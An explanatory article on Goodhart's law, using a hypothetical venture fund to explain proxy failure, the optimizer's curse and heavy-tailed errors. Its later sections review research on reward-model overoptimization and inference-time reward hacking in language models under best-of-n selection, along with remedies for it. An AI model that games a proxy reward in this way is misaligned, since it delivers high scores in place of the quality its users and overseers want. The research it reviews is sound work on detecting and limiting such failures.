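# Goodhart's law in choosing ventures: when a model optimises a measured sign of success instead of the funder's goal

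## What a success proxy is and how it can part from the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to track its goal less well once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about the money supply, and it applies equally to anyone who uses a number to choose among new ventures, such as an investor ranking startups, a lender ranking borrowers or a foundation ranking projects. Many of these funders now use models that predict an outcome recorded in a database, such as whether a company later raised more money, but the database usually doesn't record what the funder actually wants.

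### One fund and its model

A hypothetical fund receives 1,000 applications and can back ten. Its staff cannot read them all carefully, so they train a model on records of several thousand older companies and use it to rank the applicants. The fund then backs the top ten.

The fund's goal is what it wants from those ten. For an investor the goal is financial return; for a charitable funder it may be new knowledge, or some benefit to people who will never pay for it. Nobody can observe either on the day of the decision, so the fund needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal that it can use to rank or choose. This fund has two. The first is the label, which stands in for the goal. It is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, for instance "acquired or listed on a stock exchange within five years of founding". The second is the score, which stands in for the label. It is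 the number that the model gives each applicant, here an estimate of how likely that outcome is. The model computes the score from features, which are pieces of information about the applicant, such as where the founders studied or how many people they employ.

In *Quantifying Founder-Market Fit*, Gonchar, Diaz and colleagues (2026) built a model of this type. It predicts whether a company will be acquired or have an IPO (its first sale of shares to the public), as opposed to failing, within five years of founding. It does not predict an investor's return. Its features include the prestige of the founders' universities and employers, personality traits inferred from their posts on X, and how well their background matches the company's industry. The researchers measured this match by converting descriptions of founders and industries into vectors and calculating their similarity, with starting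 weights of 30% for education, 30% for work experience and 40% for job titles.

Training a model on the return itself is difficult because even the exits (acquisitions and IPOs) that produce it are rare, as Gonchar and colleagues point out, and they typically come years after founding. To compensate for this rarity, the same researchers balanced their training data at 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, partly by generating artificial examples of success. Others use outcomes that arrive sooner, such as a further funding round, length of survival or a growth milestone. These provide more data earlier, but they are usually less direct measures of what the funder wants.

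| Label | What it leaves out for an investor | What it leaves out for a charitable funder |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Size: a company can pay its founders' salaries for ten years and return nothing | Whether the project helps anyone; a project that finishes its job and closes counts as a failure |
| Follow-on funding | What the shares will finally be worth; the label records other investors' opinion | Any benefit for which no investor expects to be paid |
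| Exit (acquisition or IPO) | The price: a sale at a loss counts the same as a triumph | What the buyer does with the product afterwards, and all work that nobody meant to sell |
| Revenue | Costs, and the prospects of companies that have nothing to sell yet | Benefits to people who cannot pay, and knowledge given away free |

Two made-up applicants show how much such an omission can matter. Company A makes a small software tool and has a 40% chance of being bought by a larger firm at a price that gives investors 1.5 times their money. Company B works on a new battery chemistry and has a 4% chance of an exit that would return 100 times the money. If both are otherwise worth nothing, a unit of money returns 0.6 on average in A and 4 in B. A model that perfectly estimated the chance of an exit would still score A ten times as high as B. A hundredfold return and a modest sale get the same label,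 so the mismatch is worst where returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values dominate totals and averages.

### The origin of the law

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. That amount can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart acknowledges in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

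Goodhart had watched this happen in Britain, where the authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984) described operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprinted version of a 1975 paper. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" to control something. The remark was a joke of sorts, and Goodhart said it was based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. It has since become better known than "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles", as Goodhart told an interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data*.

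The central banks searched past data for the quantity with the best fit and then acted on it. A fund that trains a model does much the same with many quantities at once. Economists already knew from the Lucas critique that a target changes the behaviour of the people under control. Goodhart adds that it also changes the behaviour of the authority, which would like to report success. A fund manager whose bonus depends on how many portfolio companies raise another round will want to help them raise one and may not check the terms.

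*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that the American social scientist Donald Campbell arrived at much the same idea independently, and arguably earlier. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the statistic and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors whose fee depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to particular test items.

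The best-known wording came later still. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, an essay on audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's original and also stronger, because he described a tendency and she made the claim without qualification. The difference matters to a fund because a score that has lost part of its connection with the goal can still help it choose better than whatever it would use instead.

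### Four ways for a proxy to fail

None of these formulations gives a mechanism by which the proxy parts from the goal. Scott Garrabrant proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that there are at least four, and Manheim and Garrabrant later set them out more formally. In their basic set-up, a chooser cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and accepts every option whose M reaches a threshold. In the invented fund, M is the score and the threshold is the tenth-ranked applicant's score. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure, which is how selective the chooser is. The fund's selection pressure is one pick in a hundred.

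Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. If M equals G plus random error, an option with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large error in its favour. The top-ranked startup is probably a good company, but the model probably overrates it. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four types and the hardest to avoid, as it appears whenever proxy and goal are not identical. A fund should still choose the highest-scoring startups, but expect them to do less well than their scores suggest. One reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this is just the irreducible error of any imperfect measure, and that the law ought to be about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some force as a point about naming. But the same reply grants that people may underestimate how much error remains even when two quantities are highly correlated, and a fund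 that reads its scores as forecasts would be making that mistake.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the correlation was observed. Among ordinary startups, fast hiring may go with a healthy business, but the startup that hires fastest may be three months from running out of cash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search scales up. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A model may use a simplified relationship that is accurate enough in the usual range but wrong outside it, or the relationship may itself change beyond some point, so that even a perfect description of the usual range would mislead.

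Garrabrant gives an example in which the proxy and the goal are correlated, both have bell-shaped distributions, and no option can lie outside a large circle around the origin. Someone who draws a few options and keeps the one with the highest proxy tends to get a good value of the goal too. More draws help at first, but with an enormous number, the chosen option is at the edge of the circle where the proxy is largest and the goal is close to zero. This differs from regressional Goodhart with bell-shaped noise, where harder selection keeps raising the expected goal, though by less than the score suggests.

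Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts to raise a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Suppose that startups with a famous investor on the board do better because famous investors pick good companies. A fund that pays a famous investor to join the board of every company it backs would then give those companies the sign of quality without improving them. Garrabrant's test for this kind of failure is whether it disappears when the chooser only picks among existing options and does nothing to raise the proxy. A fund that ranks applicants, funds ten and leaves them alone is therefore largely safe from it, but an accelerator is not, because it coaches the companies it chooses. Manheim and Garrabrant give a cruder example, in which a teacher raises students' grades by changing them, so the students learn no more and the grades stop measuring what they have learned.

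Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. For example, founders who hear that the model rewards large teams can list their friends as employees. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an agent who already has a different goal, and exploits the chooser's metric to reach it, from an agent whose goal the chooser has changed by offering a reward. Funding is this kind of reward. They call the second case the cobra effect, after a "supposed" episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Garrabrant thinks adversarial Goodhart is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark. He also notes that adversaries can exploit extremal Goodhart, because they can tamper with a few extreme cases more easily than with all of them.

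### In the model and in the applicants

A fund also needs to know where the gap between proxy and goal arises, because the remedies differ. It can arise in the model before any applicant has heard of the fund. Training fits the score to the label, so wherever the label differs from the goal, a better fit reproduces the difference more faithfully. The model that ranked company A above company B was sound as a predictor of exits, so more data and a better algorithm would not have changed the ranking. Only a different label or a separate estimate of the size of the exit could have changed it. The training records may also be unrepresentative. Gonchar and colleagues kept only companies that had raised at least one round of funding. That filter was sensible for their purpose, but a model trained on those records can learn nothing from the companies that every investor turned down.

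The score can also diverge from the goal because applicants respond to it once the fund starts using it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describe this with a simple model. A statistician fits a linear formula to past data that applicants had not manipulated, then publishes it. Later applicants may alter their features, at some cost, to raise their predicted outcome. Suppose the formula gives a feature a positive weight b, and altering that feature by a costs the applicant c × a²/2. The applicant gains b × a, so the best choice is a = b/c, which raises the score by b²/c. Applicants therefore tamper most with the features that predicted best in the old data, because those carry the largest weights.

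If every applicant faces the same costs of altering a feature, every score rises by the same amount. The statistician can subtract that amount, and the ranking doesn't change, though all the applicants have borne the cost for nothing. If the cost instead depends on the percentage by which an applicant alters a feature, applicants with larger true values inflate their scores by more, and the statistician has to shrink the model's weights. Both corrections assume that the statistician knows the costs and that applicants can all tamper equally easily. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences in that ability make it impossible to remove the bias entirely. Such differences matter to a fund with ten places because a founder who is good at dressing up an application can displace one who is not. The usual check, testing the model on past companies that it did not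 see in training, will not reveal the problem, because those companies had no reason to dress up for a score that did not yet exist.

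## What happens to true quality when only the top scores are kept

Suppose that no applicant games the fund's score and that its only errors are random. The fund keeps the ten highest-scoring of its 1,000 applicants, and applicants whose scores were raised by error are overrepresented among those ten. The true quality of the ten depends on how large the errors usually are and, less obviously, on how often they are extremely large.

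### The choice worked through in numbers

Suppose applicants' true value, V, follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. The score is S = V + E, where the error E is also normal, independent of V, and has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 3. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between score and true value is 0.5.

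If an applicant scores s, the fund should expect a true value of s/4, or E[V | S = s] = s/4. An error of variance 3 has the same distribution as the sum of three independent normal errors of variance 1, so the score can be treated as the sum of four independent quantities with identical distributions, one of which is V. If the fund knows only that the four add up to s, it has no reason to expect any of them to be larger than the others, so each contributes s/4 on average. For other variances, the fraction 1/4 becomes Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), the share of the variation in scores that comes from true value.

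The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The fund's picks therefore average about 5.3 on the score and a quarter of that, 1.3, in true value. A manager who read the scores as forecasts would overestimate the picks' true value fourfold. But ten applicants chosen at random would average zero, and only about one in fifteen of the fund's picks is worse than the average applicant. With a perfect score, the picks would average 2.67 in true value, so a correlation of 0.5 achieves half of the possible gain.

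| Share kept | Average score | Average true value | Average true value with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.51 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.73 | 1.68 | 3.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.90 | 2.47 | 4.95 |

Harder selection always helps in this model, though each tenfold tightening adds less than the one before.

A fund that looks only at its picks could easily conclude that a successful score has failed. Among the top 1%, the correlation between score and true value is only about 0.18, because these applicants have similar scores but still differ a lot in quality. Ten picks are too few to distinguish that correlation from zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the correlation goes to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly when the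 errors are normally distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign because the expected quality of the picks keeps rising even as the score loses its ability to rank them. A fund that wants to test its score therefore needs outcomes for some low-scoring applicants too.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on true value. If c is the covariance between error and true value (a measure of how they move together), the fund's fraction of 1/4 becomes (1 + c)/(4 + 2c). This is 1/3 when c is 1, and zero when c is −1. When c is below −1, applicants with higher scores are worse on average. The score would have to overrate weak applicants and underrate strong ones quite severely for this to happen, and it is possible here only because the errors vary more than true value does.

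### The optimizer's curse

Picking the highest scores creates a bias even when the scores are unbiased, meaning that applicants at each level of true value score that value on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this for a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are independent and unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 in the first case and 1.54 in the second.

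Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the expected disappointment can never be negative. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. Because the estimates are unbiased, this excess averages zero for the truly best option, so it must average zero or more for the chosen one.

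Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributed that figure to an error in their simulation, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first reported. Errors that the options share also weaken it. If a model overrates every software company by the same amount, a fund will think too highly of software, but the ranking of software companies against each other won't change.

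Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with what the decision maker expected beforehand. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Here, the fund would divide every score by four, which turns the picks' 5.3 into the correct 1.3. This leaves the ranking unchanged but can change the decision. If an investment is worth making only when its true value exceeds 2, the fund would accept the typical pick on its raw score but reject it after shrinkage.

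Shrinkage changes the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one applicant scores 5 with an error variance of 3, and another with a longer track record scores 3 with an error variance of 1. The first score shrinks to 5/4 = 1.25 and the second to 3/2 = 1.5, so the fund should prefer the second applicant. Young companies with thin records tend to have noisy scores, so ranking by raw score will put too many of them at the top and at the bottom.

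Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from. A fund has to estimate how much applicants really differ and how noisy its score is, and if it gets these wrong, it will shrink the scores by the wrong amount. A model that fits its label by least squares on plenty of data does much of this shrinking during training, but only for the label, and only if new applicants resemble those in the training data.

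Whether to correct the winner's estimate depends on what the estimate is for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies experiments in which a firm tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. It distinguishes how far the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's true mean, how far it exceeds the best treatment's true mean, and the regret, which is what the firm loses by adopting the wrong treatment. If the estimate is 10, the winner's true mean is 6 and the best treatment's true mean is 7, these quantities are 4, 3 and 1. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest, while a method that splits the data was better for forecasting the winner's performance unless the treatments differed widely. The corrections can also add so much variance that a firm can no longer tell whether the winner beats what it already had.

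Large technology companies use such corrections. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) tested their correction on real experiments at Meta and report less bias than existing methods, even where the data substantially violated the model's assumptions. A sensible fund would keep a shrunk figure for budgets and promises, separate from the score it uses to choose ventures.

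### When a few errors are enormous

Normal errors are rarely huge, but suppose a data fault gives ten of 10,000 applications a score of 100, whatever the applicant's quality, while the other 9,990 scores stay the same. A fund that keeps the top 10% selects all ten faulty applications and 990 sound ones, and the average true value of its picks is about 0.87. If it keeps the top 1%, the faulty applications make up a tenth of its picks, and the average is about 1.2. If it keeps the top 0.1%, it selects only the faulty applications, and the average is zero, the same as if it had chosen at random.

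Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, showed that something similar can happen without any such fault, because of the shape of the error's tail, the part of its distribution far from the average. Normal tails drop off so fast that fewer than one in a hundred draws that pass four standard deviations also pass five. A very high score is therefore most likely to combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is much rarer. With heavy tails, more extreme values are only a little less likely, so one of the two usually makes up nearly all of a very high score. If the error has the heavier tail, it will nearly always be the error.

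*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, E[V | V + E ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. As the fund raises its threshold, the expected quality of its picks may rise for a while but eventually falls back towards that of an applicant drawn at random. The theorem assumes that V and E are independent and that V has a finite mean. E must be subexponential, which means roughly that when two independent errors add up to something very large, one of them accounts for almost all of it. V must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than E, so that for some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(E > t) goes to zero as t grows.

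If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true value has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the expected true value of the picks grows without limit as the threshold rises. If both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier. When true value has the heavier tail by enough, the theorem applies with true value and error swapped, so a very high score comes almost entirely from true value. That is encouraging for an investor whose returns are heavy-tailed, provided the score is an estimate of returns.

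El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens as selection tightens towards the limit, for a goal that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the expected goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor harms. They call this weak Goodhart. With heavier-tailed power-law errors, the expected goal rises and then falls back to its level without selection. While it is falling, score and goal are negatively correlated among the picks, which they call strong Goodhart. This happens because a power-law error that has to exceed some large amount tends to overshoot it by a margin proportional to that amount. Weak applicants need larger errors to reach the threshold, so those who reach it tend to overshoot by more and are overrepresented among the very highest scores.

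From this El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a severe rule of thumb: if the correlation between score and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14%, and keeping the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. As general advice this is much too pessimistic. At the fund's correlation of 0.5 the formula gives 173%, which would rule out any selection, yet with normally distributed errors selection keeps helping however small the fraction kept. Even when goal and error both follow power laws, harm can start late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, it begins only when the chooser keeps about one option in four million.

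Independence is the weakest assumption in all of these results. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that proxies usually fail because they stop tracking the goal in unfamiliar conditions, and that this kind of failure is nothing like independent noise. Thomas and Kwa also say that independence fails in real life. Their later paper includes a simple case in which dependence alone can make a higher cutoff select worse applicants on average. True value is standard normal, and the score is exact for applicants whose true value is below −1 or above 1. The rest get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. No error is heavy-tailed, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. But the middling applicants are numerous and hard to judge, so they supply nearly all of the highest scores. Applicants who score above 1 average about 0.74 in true value, while those who score above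 4 average only about 0.32.

Results can be worse still when the errors depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but the tail is heaviest for the worst options. The expected value of the picks then falls without limit. With independent errors, selection never does worse on average than a random draw. A fund should therefore worry most about kinds of applicant that are both weak and easy to overrate. How heavy the tails are in practice has to be measured, and researchers have measured the resulting curves most directly on language models.

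### Yes/no labels and heavy-tailed returns

Investors' returns seem to be heavy-tailed. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) used Norwegian tax records to follow private individuals' investments in startups from 2003 to 2018. More than a third of the completed investments were total losses, and only about a quarter returned more than the investor had put in. The top 1% returned more than fifty times the money invested, while the average investment returned about twice. If all stakes had been equal, the top 1% would account for at least a quarter of everything paid back. The records cover every private firm, including those that failed, so they avoid the usual survivorship bias.

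A yes/no label omits this spread, and the omission can harm a whole portfolio. Suppose venture A has a 30% chance of returning three times the money and venture B has a 3% chance of returning 100 times, and both otherwise return nothing. As with the software and battery companies earlier, the label favours A, although B has the higher expected return, 3.0 per unit of money against 0.9. A fund that filled all ten places with ventures like A would lose a tenth of its money on average, and selecting more strictly on the chance of success would make it more likely to choose them.

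A fund might not notice the mistake from its own results. Ten independent ventures like A return at least the money invested 35% of the time, while ten like B do so only 26% of the time, because all ten Bs fail about three times in four. Someone who judged fund managers by whether they had got their money back would therefore prefer the manager who chose A. With 100 ventures the comparison reverses, and a portfolio of Bs gets its money back 95% of the time, compared with 22% for As. A funder that can afford only a few bets, and can't survive losing them all, may have good reason to hold some As, but judging that risk requires the size of the payoffs as well as their probabilities.

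Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, found the same pattern in 1,808 early-stage investments made through AngelList, an online investment platform. Gains followed a power law with a tail almost heavy enough to make the average return infinite. An equal stake in all 1,808 investments beat 66% of random ten-investment portfolios before fees, because most of those portfolios contained none of the very large winners. However, many of these returns were only on paper, and AngelList takes a share of the profits on its platform, so it has an interest in persuading people to invest broadly.

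AngelList takes the fitted curve too literally when it describes the regret from missing the best seed-stage deal (an investment in one of a startup's first funding rounds) as "theoretically infinite". *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) also fits a power law to venture returns, but points out that real returns have a ceiling and that the largest of the past two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the money invested. Even with a finite ceiling, the success-or-failure label is misleading. In the example, rejecting a successful B forgoes 100 units and rejecting a successful A forgoes three, but a model trained on that label counts the two mistakes as equal.

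Kwa and colleagues describe a related problem with automated stock trading. Capping the reward used to train a system is one way to limit heavy-tailed errors. But a trading system's profits are also heavy-tailed, and a capped reward gives it no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Tests of language models on picking successful founders use yes/no labels, which are the most drastic cap possible.

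Training on the returns themselves removes the cap but lets a few outliers heavily influence the model. A fund could compromise by separately estimating the chances of several outcomes, such as returning at least three, ten or fifty times the money, and weighting each by its size. The highest outcome matters most and has the least data. If returns were distributed as in Norway, a training set of 1,000 past investments would contain only about ten that returned at least fifty times the money.

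## Measuring the effect of selection pressure in language models

A fund learns how its picks turned out only years later, and it rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have done with its money. With a language model, a researcher can instead generate thousands of answers to the same question and score all of them, including those nobody would have picked, on both the proxy and something close to the goal.

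The usual way to select among a language model's answers is best-of-n. The model writes n answers, a second model called a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The reward model is trained on comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers, so its score predicts human preference. A fund that keeps the top-scored applicant out of n selects in the same way, and in both cases a larger n means more selection pressure.

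### The rise and fall of true quality

People's judgements are too expensive to collect for thousands of answers per question, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) in place of people. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the goal. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled using the gold model's scores. Finally, they selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold score of each selected answer.

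They measured selection pressure by KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the selected answers with the model's ordinary ones. Suppose each answer has a percentile u, between 0 and 1, for its proxy score. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any percentile, while the best of n has the density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) over selected answers, and ln u averages −1/n among them, so

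KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, which is then about 1.9, and found that the average gold score of the selected answers followed the curve

R = d(α − βd).

Ordinary answers average zero on this scale. The constant α sets how quickly selection pays off at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears away. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. If a proxy's curve happened to peak at n = 100, the formula would give these values:

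| n | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 22% |

The peak is broad. Choosing from ten times as many answers as the optimum loses 8% of the gain, and choosing from about five million loses all of it. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

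If true values and errors were independent and normal, as in the fund's worked example, the gold score would never start to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not test this interpretation separately, and they acknowledge that errors with a different distribution could also bend the curve.

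Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxy, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were already better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This suggests that the right stopping point depends more on the proxy than on the quality of the answers, though the comparison covered only two sizes of answer-writing model.

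Results for individual questions are much noisier than the averages. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's highest-scoring answer out of ten was "A sponge", which is correct. Its highest-scoring answer out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, and out of 30,000 it was one about potholes. The gold model scored these three answers 0.48, −0.34 and 0.55, so it also rated the pothole answer above the sponge. The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. For a fund, this is like testing how well a score predicts exits without testing whether those exits produce good returns.

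### Later tests, some with answers that can be checked

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts as the goal. Mathematics questions don't need a gold model, because an answer is either right or wrong. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,319 school-level word problems, three small language models and two reward models. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from taking a single answer to taking the best of 256.

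| Model writing the answers | With the weaker reward model | With the stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

The same selection pressure produced anything from a small loss to a very large gain. With the weaker reward model, the average score of the selected answers kept rising with n even where their accuracy fell, so the decline could not be detected from the score. For Qwen, the strongest of the three models generating answers, any selection by that reward model made results worse, so the best n was 1.

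Losses can be much larger. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that accuracy on the same kind of word problem peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 is a long, orderly solution to a problem about laundry, but it halves the wrong person's laundry and gets the wrong result.

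A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail in this way. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case the loss from best-of-n grows at least in proportion to ε√n, up to a ceiling, where ε is the reward model's error. The proof uses a bad answer that the reward model overrates. This answer is too rare to affect the average error much, but drawing more answers makes it more likely to appear.

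How far selection can safely go also depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That score rose very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

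They derive the pattern from a simplified model in which true values are normal and the chooser has M comparisons to go on. No method of choosing can then gain more than

σ√(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true values and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once KL exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more selection can't raise this ceiling, and only more data can. The formula doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak, but it does imply that a chooser with few past outcomes should select less hard. Real gold scores were somewhat skewed in the four examples that Aouad and colleagues checked, and the predicted growth still fitted well.

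### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to limit n, which requires some evidence about where the peak is. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate it from a log of one answer per question, each marked right or wrong. They give most weight to the logged answers that would probably have been selected from n. For Qwen with the weaker reward model, the optimizer's curse meant that simply taking the n with the best estimate led to a harmful n in 73% or 77% of trials, depending on the estimator.

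Their safer rule compares each n with taking a single answer, and accepts a larger n only if even a pessimistic estimate shows an improvement. It cut the harmful choices to 14% with one estimator and 1% with the other, but it also reduced the gains where selection worked well. For Gemma with the stronger reward model, the average gain fell from 22.9 to 20.6 points with the first estimator, and from 21.9 to 16.2 with the second.

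Another approach leaves n unchanged but doesn't always take the top-scoring answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a soft version of best-of-n, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is random when λ = 0 and is almost always the top-scoring answer when λ is large. In a test where the researchers made the scores misleading only among the top 5% of answers, the best λ improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around n = 50. Finding that λ required a sample of answers whose true quality was known.

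Khalaf and colleagues also offer a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, which would make the peak easy to find. They state it too broadly, because if quality rises with the score, collapses in the top 1% of scores and recovers in the top 0.01%, the best-of-n curve can rise, fall and rise again. The theorem does hold when quality, plotted against score, changes direction at most once.

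Soft selection has done less well in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it by choosing among 75 candidate actions and reports a modest benefit. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

A chooser can also use several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) scored each answer by either the lowest of the models' scores or their average with a penalty for disagreement. In the gold-model setting, this practically eliminated the decline under best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%. However, combining scores can't remove an error that all the reward models share, such as a bias towards long answers learned from the same labels.

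Yu and colleagues instead penalise unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network is less accurate on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. On the word problems, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. The wrong laundry answer dropped from first place to 996th. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the corrected score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most familiar answer worked better, giving 22.1% at n = 512.

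*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposed an earlier remedy that keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the ordinary one. Yu and colleagues report that this prevents the decline but seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, and they call it overly conservative. Block is an author of both papers.

A penalty on unfamiliarity would protect a venture fund from bizarre failures, but it could also screen out some of the applicants the fund most wants. A strange solution to a school mathematics problem is usually wrong, whereas the rare companies that produce most of an investor's returns may well look unlike those in the training data.

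### From sampled answers to applicants

A researcher can sample another 10,000 answers from the same distribution, but a fund that advertises for more applicants may attract people of a different quality. A fund choosing ten of 1,000 applicants also applies far less selection pressure than the n = 60,000 at the end of Gao and colleagues' curve. Whether that pressure is low enough to be safe depends on the score, as the losses at n = 256 show.

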